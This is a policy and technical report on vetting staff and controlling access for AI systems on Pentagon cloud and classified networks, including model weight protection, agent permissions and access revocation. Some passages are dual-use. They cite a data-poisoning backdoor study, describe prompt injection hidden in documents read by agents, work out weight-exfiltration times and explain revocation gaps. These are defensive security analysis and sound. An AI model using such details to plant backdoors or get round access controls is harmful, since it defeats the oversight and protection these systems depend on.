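Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025 and requires the Pentagon to keep people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea away from its cloud systems. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, identifies the provision as section 1692. By its account, the ban covers maintaining, administering or using the systems, receiving information from them, and accessing them indirectly, even when a U.S. citizen supervises. The argument that the engineer only gave advice would therefore fail. The Pentagon must also review its existing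 cloud contracts and brief Congress every year on how well the controls work.

Published accounts disagree about whether the law bars people by location or by citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) described people "physically located in certain nations," and ProPublica wrote of anyone "based in" them, but GovWin described citizens of those countries. GovWin's wording may reflect an earlier version of the idea, since Representative Elise Stefanik had proposed a citizenship test in her *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). DISA's rules would let a Chinese citizen with a green card who works in Seattle work at level 5. A law based on location would also allow this, but one based on citizenship would not. An American working from Shanghai would be barred only if the law is based on location.

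Release 7 of DISA's guide, from June 2026, seems to end digital escorting, even for engineers from friendly countries. This account relies on InfusionPoints, which sells compliance help and so has some interest in making the rules sound demanding. Providers may still escort people such as janitors, delivery workers and inspectors, who enter the building but have no electronic access. Anyone who connects remotely, runs commands, views protected information or gives technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves.

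The revision also counts far more people as administrators. InfusionPoints quotes it as "ALL CSP PERSONNEL ARE CONSIDERED ADMINISTRATORS who have access to the information systems," where CSP means cloud service provider. A support analyst who can open a monitoring screen may now fall under the same rule as an engineer with full control, although InfusionPoints says providers still have to interpret what counts as access.

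| Level | Who may work on the system | Minimum investigation, January 2025 | Minimum investigation, June 2026, per InfusionPoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anyone | Tier 1 | No change reported |
| 4 | U.S. citizens, nationals and other U.S. persons | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| 5 | As at level 4 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customers' data | Tier 3 |
| 6 | U.S. citizens | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 for the widest-reaching jobs | Tier 3, plus eligibility for classified information and a need to know |

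The biggest change is that level 4 staff, and level 5 staff who don't handle customers' data, now need the type of investigation that supports a Secret clearance, even though they will never see classified information. Permanent residents can apparently still work at these levels, but they must go through the same investigation despite being ineligible for the clearance. InfusionPoints does not mention Tier 4, so it is unclear whether level 5 staff who handle customers' data still need it.

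Providers can't order these investigations themselves, and the government's queues are long. InfusionPoints advises providers to use a formal plan with a deadline to record each person who doesn't meet the requirements, and to arrange any interim access with the authorizing official. It also wants the Pentagon to phase the rules in, reasonably arguing that a provider waiting for an investigation differs from one that ignores the requirement.

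### Applying the rules to an AI developer

DISA wrote these rules for cloud providers, and the company that trained a model may not be a cloud provider. The company's staff can still be covered if they work on the running service, because InfusionPoints tells providers to count contractors, vendors and outside support staff. The table sorts a developer's staff by what they can access. The last column is an interpretation of the rules, since DISA has not published such a list.

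| Role | What the person can reach | Covered by the personnel rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engineer, who keeps the model running | The servers, with the prompts and weights in their memory | Yes |
| On-call support | The same servers, during a failure | Yes, even for one short session |
| Safety monitoring staff | Flagged prompts and answers | Yes, if they see the users' text |
| Engineer who builds updates | The new software before delivery | Only if they can also install it or trigger its installation |
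| Training researcher, data worker or rater | The weights before delivery | No |

Vetting rules are easiest to break in on-call support. Many software companies pass on-call duty between offices around the world so that nobody has to work at night. If the London office takes over a level 5 service at midnight in San Francisco, the engineer who answers the alarm may be a British citizen who isn't allowed to log in. She can't get around this by telling an American colleague what to type, because that would be digital escorting again.

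Whether engineers who build updates must be vetted depends on the network. A level 5 service may install new software automatically once an engineer approves it at the developer's office. That engineer can in effect run commands on the system without an account there, and InfusionPoints warns providers to trace access through automation and shared tools. On an air-gapped level 6 network, someone at the site has to bring the update in and install it. The engineer who built it has no access in the ordinary sense, although the code still runs on Secret data.

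DISA's personnel rules don't cover people who only help train a model, including the researchers who design the training, the engineers who run it, the workers who collect and filter the text, and the raters who judge which of the model's answers are better. All of them may finish their work months before the Pentagon receives a copy of the model. DISA does express concern in its 2025 guide about provider staff whose duties can affect a system's security, and one could stretch that to cover training. But the nationality rule applies to people with access to the system or its information, and a researcher who has never connected to the network doesn't have access to either.

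There is a good reason not to extend the rule further. When Crowley pressed a FedRAMP official about a product from another vendor, such as IBM, the official couldn't say for certain that only U.S. citizens had worked on its code. The Pentagon uses software written all over the world and would have very little left if it accepted only code by vetted Americans, so it relies on testing and the vendor's own controls instead.

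That approach works less well for model weights than for ordinary code. A skilled reviewer can check a suspicious program line by line, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. A cleared engineer who installs a new model from uncleared colleagues is in some ways like the escort who pasted in commands she couldn't judge. The engineer has important advantages, including test results, a signed record of where the files came from, and days instead of minutes to check them. But even an expert can't confirm by inspection that the weights are harmless, so the Pentagon's demand for technically qualified escorts would solve little here.

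Vetting the staff who train a model would help only up to a point, because much training text comes from the public internet and an attacker may not need a job at the developer to tamper with it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters using about 250 malicious documents. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the models were small by current standards.

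In Section 1513 of the same defense act, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, Congress orders a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires. The framework covers model weights, training data and source code, and applies to companies that develop models under Pentagon contracts as well as those that host them. It must address data poisoning, tampering and theft. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

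Section 1513 does not itself require background checks for training staff. It mentions insider threats only in connection with the Pentagon's own workforce. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes it as applying mainly to the government. The section will affect companies when the Pentagon changes its procurement rules. The Pentagon could then ask for vetting of the people who train models, but Congress also told it to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress required a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework.

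### The directive of June 12, 2026

DISA's rules don't cover the people who build models, but a Commerce Department order did. On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models and didn't restore them until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the episode as part of what amounts to a licensing system.

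Export law makes such an order possible because it covers people as well as shipments. U.S. rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export," though they normally exempt permanent residents. A ban can also affect far more people than it targets. A company with customers around the world rarely knows each user's nationality, so the simplest way to comply may be to block all users.

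At impact level 6, the government applies both a nationality rule and a clearance requirement. An employer can check someone's nationality in minutes from a passport, but this reveals nothing about their conduct, which a clearance investigation takes months to examine. Under the June directive, an American hired the day before could use the models, but a foreign researcher who had helped build them could not, however long she had worked at Anthropic or however carefully the company had checked her.

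### The case for and against nationality as a test

The best argument for a nationality rule is that an engineer's home government can apply legal pressure. Jeremy Daum, a China specialist at Yale Law School, told ProPublica that it would be hard for a Chinese citizen or company "to meaningfully resist" a direct request from the security forces. Even an engineer who admires the United States may have no safe way to refuse. A background investigation would do little to remove this danger, because American investigators can't easily check records or interview neighbors in China, and an honest person can still come under pressure later.

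Nationality rules are also clear and inexpensive to apply. A provider can check the nationality of ten thousand employees in a week, and an auditor can verify the result. Staff who live in the United States can also be prosecuted there if they steal something.

However, nationality is a poor guide to who will leak secrets or spy. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were both U.S. citizens. A nationality rule produces an even higher share of false alarms than continuous vetting does, because it flags every foreigner and very few of them are spies. It also misses every citizen who is a spy. Erickson told ProPublica that he had no reason to suspect people more because of where they came from. That is fair about individuals, but it doesn't account for what their governments can make them do.

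Restricting staff by nationality is unusually damaging in AI. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Of those in roughly the top fifth who worked at U.S. institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so about 63% had first studied abroad. That overstates how many a nationality rule would exclude, because some have since become citizens and others have green cards. Even so, a citizens-only rule for everyone who trains a model could remove a large share of a developer's best people, some of whom would probably go to work for a competitor abroad.

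The risk of legal pressure is a stronger reason to restrict where staff work than to restrict which passport they hold. Chinese police can visit an engineer in Shanghai but not her cousin in Seattle. They can threaten the cousin's parents in China, but they could still do that if he became an American citizen. If he applied for a clearance, investigators would at least ask him about his parents. The nationality test at impact levels 4 and 5, which accepts permanent residents and bars other foreigners, is a rough compromise between these considerations. It would also bar a British engineer in London, even though Britain is an ally and the engineer is no more exposed to Chinese pressure than many Americans are.

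## Access rosters and the technical controls that enforce them

A clearance alone doesn't give anyone an account. Each classified system has its own access roster, which lists everyone who may use it and what they may do. On an AI system, the roster has to cover software as well as people, because programs load the model's weights, copy documents into the search index and collect the logs, often when nobody is logged in.

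### What a roster entry contains

The table gives two invented entries for an Army assistant that answers questions about Secret vehicle reports.

| Field | A maintenance analyst | The program that runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her name and the certificate on her login token | The account's name and the server's certificate |
| Clearance | Secret, as confirmed in the Pentagon's clearance database | None, but the account may handle data up to Secret |
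| Need to know | Failure reports for her brigade's vehicles | The weights file and users' prompts |
| Role | May search reports and question the model | May load the weights into memory but not copy them elsewhere |
| Approver | Her supervisor and the system owner | The system owner, who also names an engineer to answer for the account |
| Expiry | The end of her assignment | Six months after approval |

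The underlying rules come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on account management, AC-2, requires an organization to specify the authorized users, their groups and roles, and the privileges of each account. Someone must approve each new account, and the organization must notify account managers when a user leaves, transfers or no longer has a need to know. NIST lets each organization set the deadlines for these notices, so a site that allows an hour and a site that allows a month can both comply with AC-2.

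### From an entry to a decision

When the analyst asks for a report, software compares her request with her entry. The rule can be written as

allow = I ∧ (C ≥ L) ∧ N ∧ R ∧ T

where ∧ means "and." I is true if she has proven her identity. C is her clearance and L is the level of the data. N is true if she has a need to know, R if her role permits the action, and T if her entry is current. If the software can't establish one of these, perhaps because a file has no classification label, it should refuse.

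Comparing C with L has to include compartments, so someone with a Top Secret clearance can't read a Secret report in a compartment she hasn't been admitted to.

The software allows a request only when every condition holds, so a high clearance can't make up for a missing need to know. But one outdated field can be enough to let the wrong person in. An analyst who transfers to another office still has a valid token, the same clearance, an active role and an unexpired roster entry. Only her need to know has changed, and that is the condition a computer is least able to check, because it depends on a supervisor's judgment. The software will keep allowing her requests until someone updates the need-to-know field.

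NIST's control on access enforcement, AC-3, requires the system to apply these approvals to every request for information or resources. The weights, the search index and the logs therefore each need their own check, in addition to the one made when a user opens the chat window, because an administrator can reach them without using the chat window.

NIST distinguishes between discretionary and mandatory access control. Under discretionary control, a user who can open a file may pass it on to others, while under mandatory control the system prevents this regardless of what the user wants. A classified system can use both, so that an analyst can share a Secret report with a colleague on the Secret network but can't send it to an unclassified account.

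### Roles and attributes

Suppose the analyst wants a Secret report on brake failures in her brigade. With role-based control, she can read it because an administrator has created a role for Secret maintenance readers in that brigade, given the role access to the brigade's folder, and assigned her to the role. With attribute-based control, the system applies a general rule that lets her read the report if her clearance is high enough, she works in maintenance, and her brigade matches the one on the report's label.

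If a user moves to another brigade, an administrator using role-based access control has to add her to the new role and remove her from the old one. Administrators tend to remember to add her, because she will complain if she can't work, but forget to remove her. With attribute-based access control, a clerk changes the brigade in her personnel record, which ends her old access and starts the new access together. If the clerk updates the record three weeks late, her access also changes three weeks late.

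Roles would also be more numerous. Covering twenty brigades, four kinds of job and two classification levels would take 160 roles, while one attribute rule could cover them all. But roles are easier to audit. To find out who can open the brake report, an auditor reads the membership list of each role that has access to the folder. With attributes, the auditor has to test every user against the rule, and the results may change the next day. A typist who labels a report with the wrong brigade can also give the wrong people access without changing the roster.

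NIST accepts either role-based or attribute-based access control for privileged accounts, which have administrative powers. A reasonable compromise is to use roles for the few administrator jobs, where a short list of names matters most, and attributes for the thousands of documents and readers.

### Login tokens and administrator accounts

The analyst inserts a hardware token and types a PIN to prove her identity. DISA's 2025 guide for mission owners requires users to log in this way to cloud systems on the Pentagon's unclassified and Secret networks unless a Pentagon review group approves an alternative. The token's chip holds a private key that never leaves it. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against a certificate that links the matching public key to her name. The server also checks that the certificate hasn't been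 revoked. Since the random number changes every time, someone who records one login can't reuse it.

A stolen password is little use without the token. But malicious software on the analyst's computer can still send requests in her name while she is logged in.

At impact levels 4 to 6, DISA also limits failed login attempts. Three failed attempts lock a privileged account until an administrator unlocks it. An ordinary user may have ten attempts if the system slows down repeated tries, and the account unlocks automatically after 30 minutes.

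Administrators should have a separate account for ordinary work. A NIST control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires them to use an unprivileged account for anything unrelated to security. An administrator who opens an infected attachment from her ordinary account exposes only what that account can reach. By contrast, RAND describes how hackers broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands hotel company, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

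### Two-person approval

Some actions are dangerous enough that no single account should be able to perform them. NIST calls the remedy dual authorization, meaning that the system carries out a command only after two authorized people approve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for operations on model weights and the keys that protect them. The document is a voluntary first draft of a standard for reaching SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, and comes from a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. At least one of the two approvers would have to be a specially vetted custodian. One reason the draft gives for the rule is that companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can.

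A system can enforce the rule with cryptography by splitting a key. To split a 256-bit key K, it generates a random 256-bit number A and calculates

B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One custodian keeps A and the other keeps B. Neither number reveals anything about K, but anyone with both can recover it as A ⊕ B. If either custodian loses a share, the key is gone, so real systems often use a scheme in which any two of, say, five shares are enough.

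In the invented vetting example, one cleared person in 10,000 was a thief, so two approvers chosen independently would both be thieves only once in 100 million pairs. The protection is weaker if a thief can recruit a partner, and NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make that harder. A thief can also deceive an honest approver. Microsoft's digital escorts were also a second check, but they often couldn't tell what the commands did.

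Approvers also stop reading requests if they get sixty a day. Two-person approval works best for rare actions, such as copying the weights, changing a key or switching off a log. At a classified site, one approver could come from the government and the other from the developer, so that neither has to rely entirely on the other's staff. Requiring two approvals causes delays. If a model server fails at three in the morning and the repair needs both approvals, it has to wait until someone wakes the second approver.

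### How rosters decay

Even a roster that is correct on the first day becomes less accurate as people change jobs. Imagine a system with 400 users, 3% of whom change jobs each month, and suppose that one change in ten never reaches the account managers. The roster gains

400 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 1.2

wrong entries a month, or about 14 in a year. A careful review every three months would keep the number below four.

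Supervisors have little reason to remove anyone from an access roster, so their reviews are often not careful. They usually hear nothing if they leave an unnecessary entry in place, but they hear within the hour if they remove someone by mistake. Letting entries lapse unless the supervisor renews them helps with this.

Shared accounts also make a roster less accurate. If five engineers use an account called "modeladmin," the log can show that modeladmin copied a file but not which engineer did it. When one of them leaves, that person can still log in until someone changes the password. NIST lists shared accounts among the account types an organization may want to prohibit.

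Service accounts, which programs use, are the easiest to forget because no resignation or transfer prompts anyone to review them. Engineers may write an account's password into a script and move on, and their successors hesitate to disable the account in case something breaks. NIST calls for disabling accounts after a period of inactivity, but that doesn't catch an abandoned program that still logs in every night. Giving each account a named owner and an expiry date is more reliable. Credentials can also leak. RAND cites dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud that companies and universities had accidentally included in public software packages.

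Emergency accounts need a separate list. NIST allows some accounts "of last resort" to stay active indefinitely so that someone can get in when the network is down. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organizations may give certain staff, including lawyers, "break glass" access to, for example, every relevant encryption key. Such an account bypasses most of the other controls, so any use should set off an alarm.

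Logs can reveal mistakes that a review missed, such as a login by someone who left in March. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), the contractor Ron Wilcom recommends that AI systems record who made each query, what they asked, which model ran, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. This record is far less useful if an administrator can edit entries about her own actions, so someone else should control the log.

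### Encryption, copies and narrow interfaces

Thousands of people may use a model, but very few of them need its weights file. The program that runs the model can read the file but should have no command for sending it anywhere, a design RAND calls a copy-resistant interface. RAND's experts disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. This design eases that disagreement because it lets many more people work with a model without being able to take its weights.

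Thiergart and colleagues extend the idea to a whole section of the network, which they call a weight enclave. Only software that has passed testing and carries an approved cryptographic signature may run there. Engineers can't type new code directly into a machine inside the enclave, although many AI researchers normally work that way all day. Each enclave must be in a single building and can't connect directly to another enclave. These rules would make it hard to train a model across several sites, but they would interfere less with the work of a classified site that mostly runs a finished model.

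A separate security guide from RAND recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, using hardware to protect them in storage, and keeping a central inventory of models. It also recommends regular backups, which conflicts with the aim of having few copies. A classified site can often do without a backup because the developer still has the original. If a replacement would take too long to deliver, the site can keep one encrypted backup, list it in the inventory and store the key elsewhere.

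Outsiders have only the developers' own accounts of their controls. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its weights, including two-person approval for access, a list of the only programs that staff computers may run, and early limits on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is a lower standard than the Pentagon needs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the draft standard, states that current best practices at frontier AI companies do not reach SL5.

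Published safety policies are also a weak guide to what AI companies do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, partly because many commitments were vague. They warn that the companies' actual practices could be better or worse than the documents suggest.

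### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Because weights files are so large, a slow connection can protect them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. An attacker could start after dinner and finish before midnight. At 10 megabits per second, the copy takes about 9.3 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing.

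| Outbound limit | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

The last column allows for a thief who first converts the weights to a more compact format and accepts a somewhat worse model.

RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work. For a service that returns only text, the arithmetic supports the first group. A fast reply delivers about 50 tokens, or 200 bytes, per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second could serve roughly 6,000 people at once, before counting the overhead of packaging the data. A thief who hid the theft in 1% of that traffic would need two and a half years.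 But a model that produces video or exports large logs would soon reach the limit.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls all the software still can't raise it. Staff would have to move anything too large for the limit on encrypted physical media. To save bandwidth, the enclave could send only the model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's version also monitors for unusual traffic and blocks it, and the company expected to lower its limits over time.

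A limit on data transfer between the model's servers and the rest of the network is needed even behind an air gap. Without the limit, an insider could quickly copy the weights to an ordinary workstation on the classified network, and from there to a portable drive. The limit slows the copy to the workstation, but it doesn't protect against a thief who removes a disk from the server or a rival who uses the model's answers to train another model.

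### Confidential computing

Encrypting a model's weights in storage and in transit doesn't protect them during use, because the chips have to decrypt them first. An administrator who controls the server can ordinarily read its memory, including the decrypted weights. Confidential computing reduces this risk by processing the weights in an area of the chip that the rest of the server can't read.

The developer needs to verify that its weights are going to a chip that hides them from the machine's administrator. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each of these chips. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with its key, a step called attestation. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If both checks pass, the server sends the decryption key for the weights in a form that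 only that chip can open. The administrator can restart or unplug the machine but sees only encrypted data.

Current chips fall short of this description. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attack. These weaknesses matter at a classified site because the person the developer worries about may be an administrator who can enter the server room. Someone might also extract the weights by combining several operations that are each allowed.

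In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, though it wasn't ready for production. Two years later, the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues still ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. A developer can't yet assume that either will protect its model from the staff of the site that runs it.

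### Who holds the keys

DISA's guide calls for the Pentagon to have exclusive control of the encryption keys for its stored data at every impact level. A mission owner can keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, or in a provider's key service that the NSA has evaluated. This is meant to make it harder for the provider's staff, or a hacker who has broken in, to read military files. If exclusive control isn't possible, the mission's authorizing official has to accept the risk.

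The developer also wants to hold the key to its weights. DISA's rule covers the Pentagon's data, so it doesn't obviously prevent a developer from keeping the key to an unmodified model. Both keys can be used in storage, with the government's protecting the prompts and documents and the developer's protecting the weights. They conflict when the model runs, because the chip needs the data and the weights in readable form at the same time.

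On a connected network, the developer could keep the key that decrypts the model's weights at its own offices and release it whenever a server starts. An air-gapped network can't reach an outside key server, so the key has to be kept inside. If the site's administrators control it, the developer has to trust them. If the developer controls it, the government has to accept that a private company could prevent a military system from restarting during a war. Splitting the key so that both must approve its use protects the weights but makes an outage more likely.

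Confidential computing offers a better arrangement in principle. Anthropic's white paper on the subject treats protecting the customer's data and protecting the developer's model as parts of one design. A module at the site could release the weights to an approved chip without any person handling the key, and the government's documents would go to the same chip under a separate key. But the government and the developer would have to agree on which software to approve, and agree again at each update. The government wouldn't want to send Secret prompts to a program it hadn't inspected, and the developer wouldn't want to release its weights to a program that could copy them.

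DISA's rule also seems to apply to weights that an agency has tuned on classified reports. If the agency trains an adapter instead, each owner can keep its own key.

### Checking permissions before the model reads

An assistant that searches classified documents has to check the user's permissions before the model sees a document. In Wilcom's example of a system without this check, the search finds a highly relevant report above the analyst's clearance, and the model works it into a short summary. The summary is a spill even though the analyst never opens the report.

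A model can't reveal anything from a report it never receives. Giving it the report with instructions not to discuss it is unreliable, because the model may paraphrase a secret without recognizing it, or a cleverly worded question may draw the secret out. Filtering the finished answer is also unreliable, because the filter would have to detect the secret in any wording.

The search software therefore has to identify the user. Wilcom recommends labeling every passage in the search index with its classification, compartments, source and existing list of permitted readers. When the analyst asks a question, the software applies the rule for roster entries to each passage and searches only the passages she may read. Anything made from the information has to carry its labels too. A saved answer that draws on three reports needs the restrictions of all three, or a colleague who later asks the same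 question may receive it without any access check.

Wilcom prefers a single index with strong filters over separate indexes for each level, because separate indexes duplicate data and lose context. This argument is good within one level, where the filters mostly enforce need to know, but it is weaker across levels. A combined index of Secret and Top Secret reports has to be on a Top Secret system, and one faulty filter could expose everything in it. With separate networks, a Secret user has no connection to the Top Secret index, so a software mistake does less damage.

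Filters also depend on accurate permissions. On many networks, someone opened a folder to everybody because it was quicker than listing names. Few people would find that folder by browsing, but an assistant can find it in seconds. An office should clean up its old permissions before it connects an assistant to its files.

### AI agents

An AI agent can open files, run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. The simplest way to set one up is to give it a service account with access to everything any user might need. This is dangerous because a user who can't open a file can ask the agent to open it for her. Letting the agent log in as the user avoids that problem, but then its actions are logged under her name and can't be told apart from her own.

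The better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and records whom it is working for. NIST's control on least privilege, also in STIG Viewer, already covers "processes acting on behalf of users." For an agent, it amounts to

agent's access = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs

where ∩ means whatever all of them have in common. The analyst may be able to read 10,000 reports and delete her own drafts. An agent that summarizes brake failures for her needs to read perhaps 300 reports and write one file, and its access should end when the task does. If it starts other agents to help, it can pass on only permissions it already has.

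These limits also contain the damage if the agent follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a document. The agent can't collect anything its user couldn't have read. It could still send the material to the wrong person, so it also needs limits on where it can write. The Bell-LaPadula model, which NIST cites as an example of mandatory control, stops a program from reading above its level or writing below it, so an agent that has read a Secret report can't copy it to an unclassified folder. An agent that works for several people should start each task with an empty memory, or it may include one user's secrets in its answer to another.

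Some risks remain even when each request is allowed. An analyst with access to 10,000 reports might open 50 in a day, while an agent with the same access could open all of them in an hour. A roster entry for an agent should therefore include a volume limit. An agent also should not count as the second person in a two-person approval. If one agent prepares a request and another approves it, both may run on the same model and make the same mistake.

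Detailed federal rules for agents are not ready. NIST planned versions of its controls for single agents and groups of agents, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), but the project, since renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, is still developing them. Until those rules exist, each authorizing official has to decide how much an agent may do. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, just above confidential computing.

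## Revoking access quickly

Taking a person's name off an access roster usually ends only some of their access. An engineer who maintains a classified AI system may have an ordinary account, an administrator account, a hardware token, a program running overnight in her name, the password to a service account and a laptop at home. Each of these has to be disabled in a different way, usually by a different person.

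### What has to stop, and who stops it

Suppose an AI developer dismisses this engineer, who works at a government site with a Secret network. NIST's controls require most of the actions in the table but let the site choose their order. Steps 2 to 4 should happen during the meeting where she is told of her dismissal.

| Step | What has to stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet, but the site needs to know when the meeting will be | The developer's personnel office |
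| 2 | Her user, administrator and remote-access accounts | The site's account managers |
| 3 | Her open sessions and access tokens | The site's system administrators |
| 4 | Her badge and door codes, and the hardware token itself | Guards and her supervisor |
| 5 | The certificates on the hardware token | The office that issued them |
| 6 | Shared passwords and service credentials she knew | The named owner of each service account |
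| 7 | Stored keys she could have copied, including any that decrypt the weights | The key custodians |
| 8 | Laptops and other devices outside the building | Whoever manages the devices |
| 9 | Her recorded access in the clearance database | The developer's security officer |

If administrators end her sessions before anyone disables her accounts, she can log in again, so the accounts come first.

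Access tokens are easy to overlook. Many systems check a login once and then give the user's browser or program an access token, a signed piece of data (not the hardware token used in a card reader) that other servers accept until it expires. Those servers may never check the central directory to see whether the account is still active, so an eight-hour access token can keep working for up to eight hours after the account is disabled. Administrators can cancel the token at each server, or change the key that signs all such tokens, which logs everyone else out too. NIST's control on session termination, AC-12, makes systems end sessions automatically after events the organization chooses, and a site would be wise to include disabling an account among them.

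Disabling a person's accounts doesn't change the shared passwords they remember. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, which reproduces NIST's current wording, requires a process for changing shared credentials when someone leaves the group. Changing a shared password is slow because every program that uses the old one needs the new one at the same moment.

Administrators also log in to servers with key files. Each server keeps its own list of the keys it accepts, and her key may be on thirty lists that aren't connected to the central directory. An AI agent she started may still be working on a long task with permissions she gave it, and someone has to stop it and cancel its credentials. If she also used the Pentagon's unclassified network, she has a second card for it, with separate certificates.

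The developer knows about the dismissal first, but the site controls the accounts. If the developer's personnel office doesn't tell the site, none of the later steps begins.

### Suspension, ineligibility, transfer and dismissal

A suspension temporarily blocks a person's access while officials look into a concern, such as an alert from continuous vetting. All of her access should stop, but the site should be able to restore it, so account managers disable her accounts instead of deleting them. The site also has to change any shared passwords she knows, because she can still use them after her own accounts are disabled.

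A person loses eligibility when the government decides they may no longer see any classified information. The decision applies everywhere, so every classified site where they have an account has to revoke their access, even if they last visited it two years ago. They may keep their job and their unclassified accounts.

A person whose need to know ends loses only the access that depended on it. An analyst who moves to another brigade is as trustworthy as before, but she loses one role or one set of documents. Dismissal ends every account that came with the job, but it doesn't necessarily end the person's eligibility, which a new employer may be able to use.

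NIST leaves these deadlines blank, but the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets them for national security systems in CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). Its values, listed below, are minimum standards, and a department may set stricter ones.

| Event | NIST control | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves, moves or no longer needs the information | AC-2 | Tell account managers within 24 hours |
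| Dismissal | PS-4 | Disable access the same day |
| Resignation | PS-4 | As soon as possible, at most 5 working days |
| Transfer | PS-5 | Remove unneeded access within 10 working days |
| A contractor's or supplier's employee leaves or moves | PS-7 | Tell the site's security manager within 1 working day |
| Discovery that a user is a high-risk individual | AC-2(13) | Disable accounts within 30 minutes |
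| An account has expired, has no owner or has been idle for 90 days | AC-2(3) | Disable within 72 hours |

Some of these time limits overlap. After someone resigns, their account soon has no owner, so at sites that must follow both rules, the 72-hour limit can apply before the five working days are up. The one-day notice under PS-7 matters most for an AI developer's staff, because the site otherwise has no reason to know that the developer has fired someone.

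The 30-minute limit applies to people who pose a significant risk. NIST's explanation, as STIG Viewer reproduces it, refers to reliable evidence that someone intends to use their access to cause harm, or that adversaries will cause harm through them. CNSS set the time limit but left each organization to decide which risks count as significant. The 30 minutes start when the risk is discovered, so a site that takes three weeks to recognize the danger still complies if it then acts within the limit. NIST calls for close coordination among administrators, lawyers and personnel managers, which is hard to achieve in half an hour unless they have agreed beforehand who may give the order.

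An engineer fired at 9 a.m. could keep her access until midnight under the same-day rule. If she was fired for misconduct, the site can treat her as high-risk and use the shorter limit.

The control AC-3(8) covers how soon a withdrawn permission affects something the person already has open. CNSS left it out of every baseline. Without such a rule, a user who loses her role at noon may be able to keep reading a document she opened at 11:55.

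### Finding out that a certificate is no longer valid

The certificate on the engineer's hardware token has a serial number and an expiry date that may be years away. Dismissing her doesn't change the chip, which still produces valid signatures, so the server must check another source to determine whether the certificate has been revoked.

One way is a certificate revocation list. The authority that issues certificates publishes a signed file with the serial numbers of those it has revoked, the time it issued the file and the time by which it will issue the next one. A server downloads the file, checks the signature and refuses any certificate on the list. It usually keeps using the same file until the next is due. If the authority publishes once a day at midnight and revokes the engineer's certificate at one in the morning, servers may accept it for another 23 hours.

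The alternative is an online status check. At login, the server sends the certificate's serial number to another machine, called a responder, which returns a signed answer of "good," "revoked" or "unknown." The answer can be only minutes old, but it isn't always fresher than a revocation list, because some responders take their answers from the latest list and servers often reuse stored answers to save time.

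Both methods normally take effect at login, so a session the engineer opened beforehand continues unless someone ends it. They also cover only certificates, not passwords or access tokens.

SIPRNet is cut off from the internet but can have its own responders, so a server on it can still make the online check. A field headquarters or a ship keeping radio silence may be unable to reach any responder. Its server must then be set either to accept certificates it can't check, which lets in someone whose certificate has been revoked, or to refuse them, which locks everyone out, possibly during a battle.

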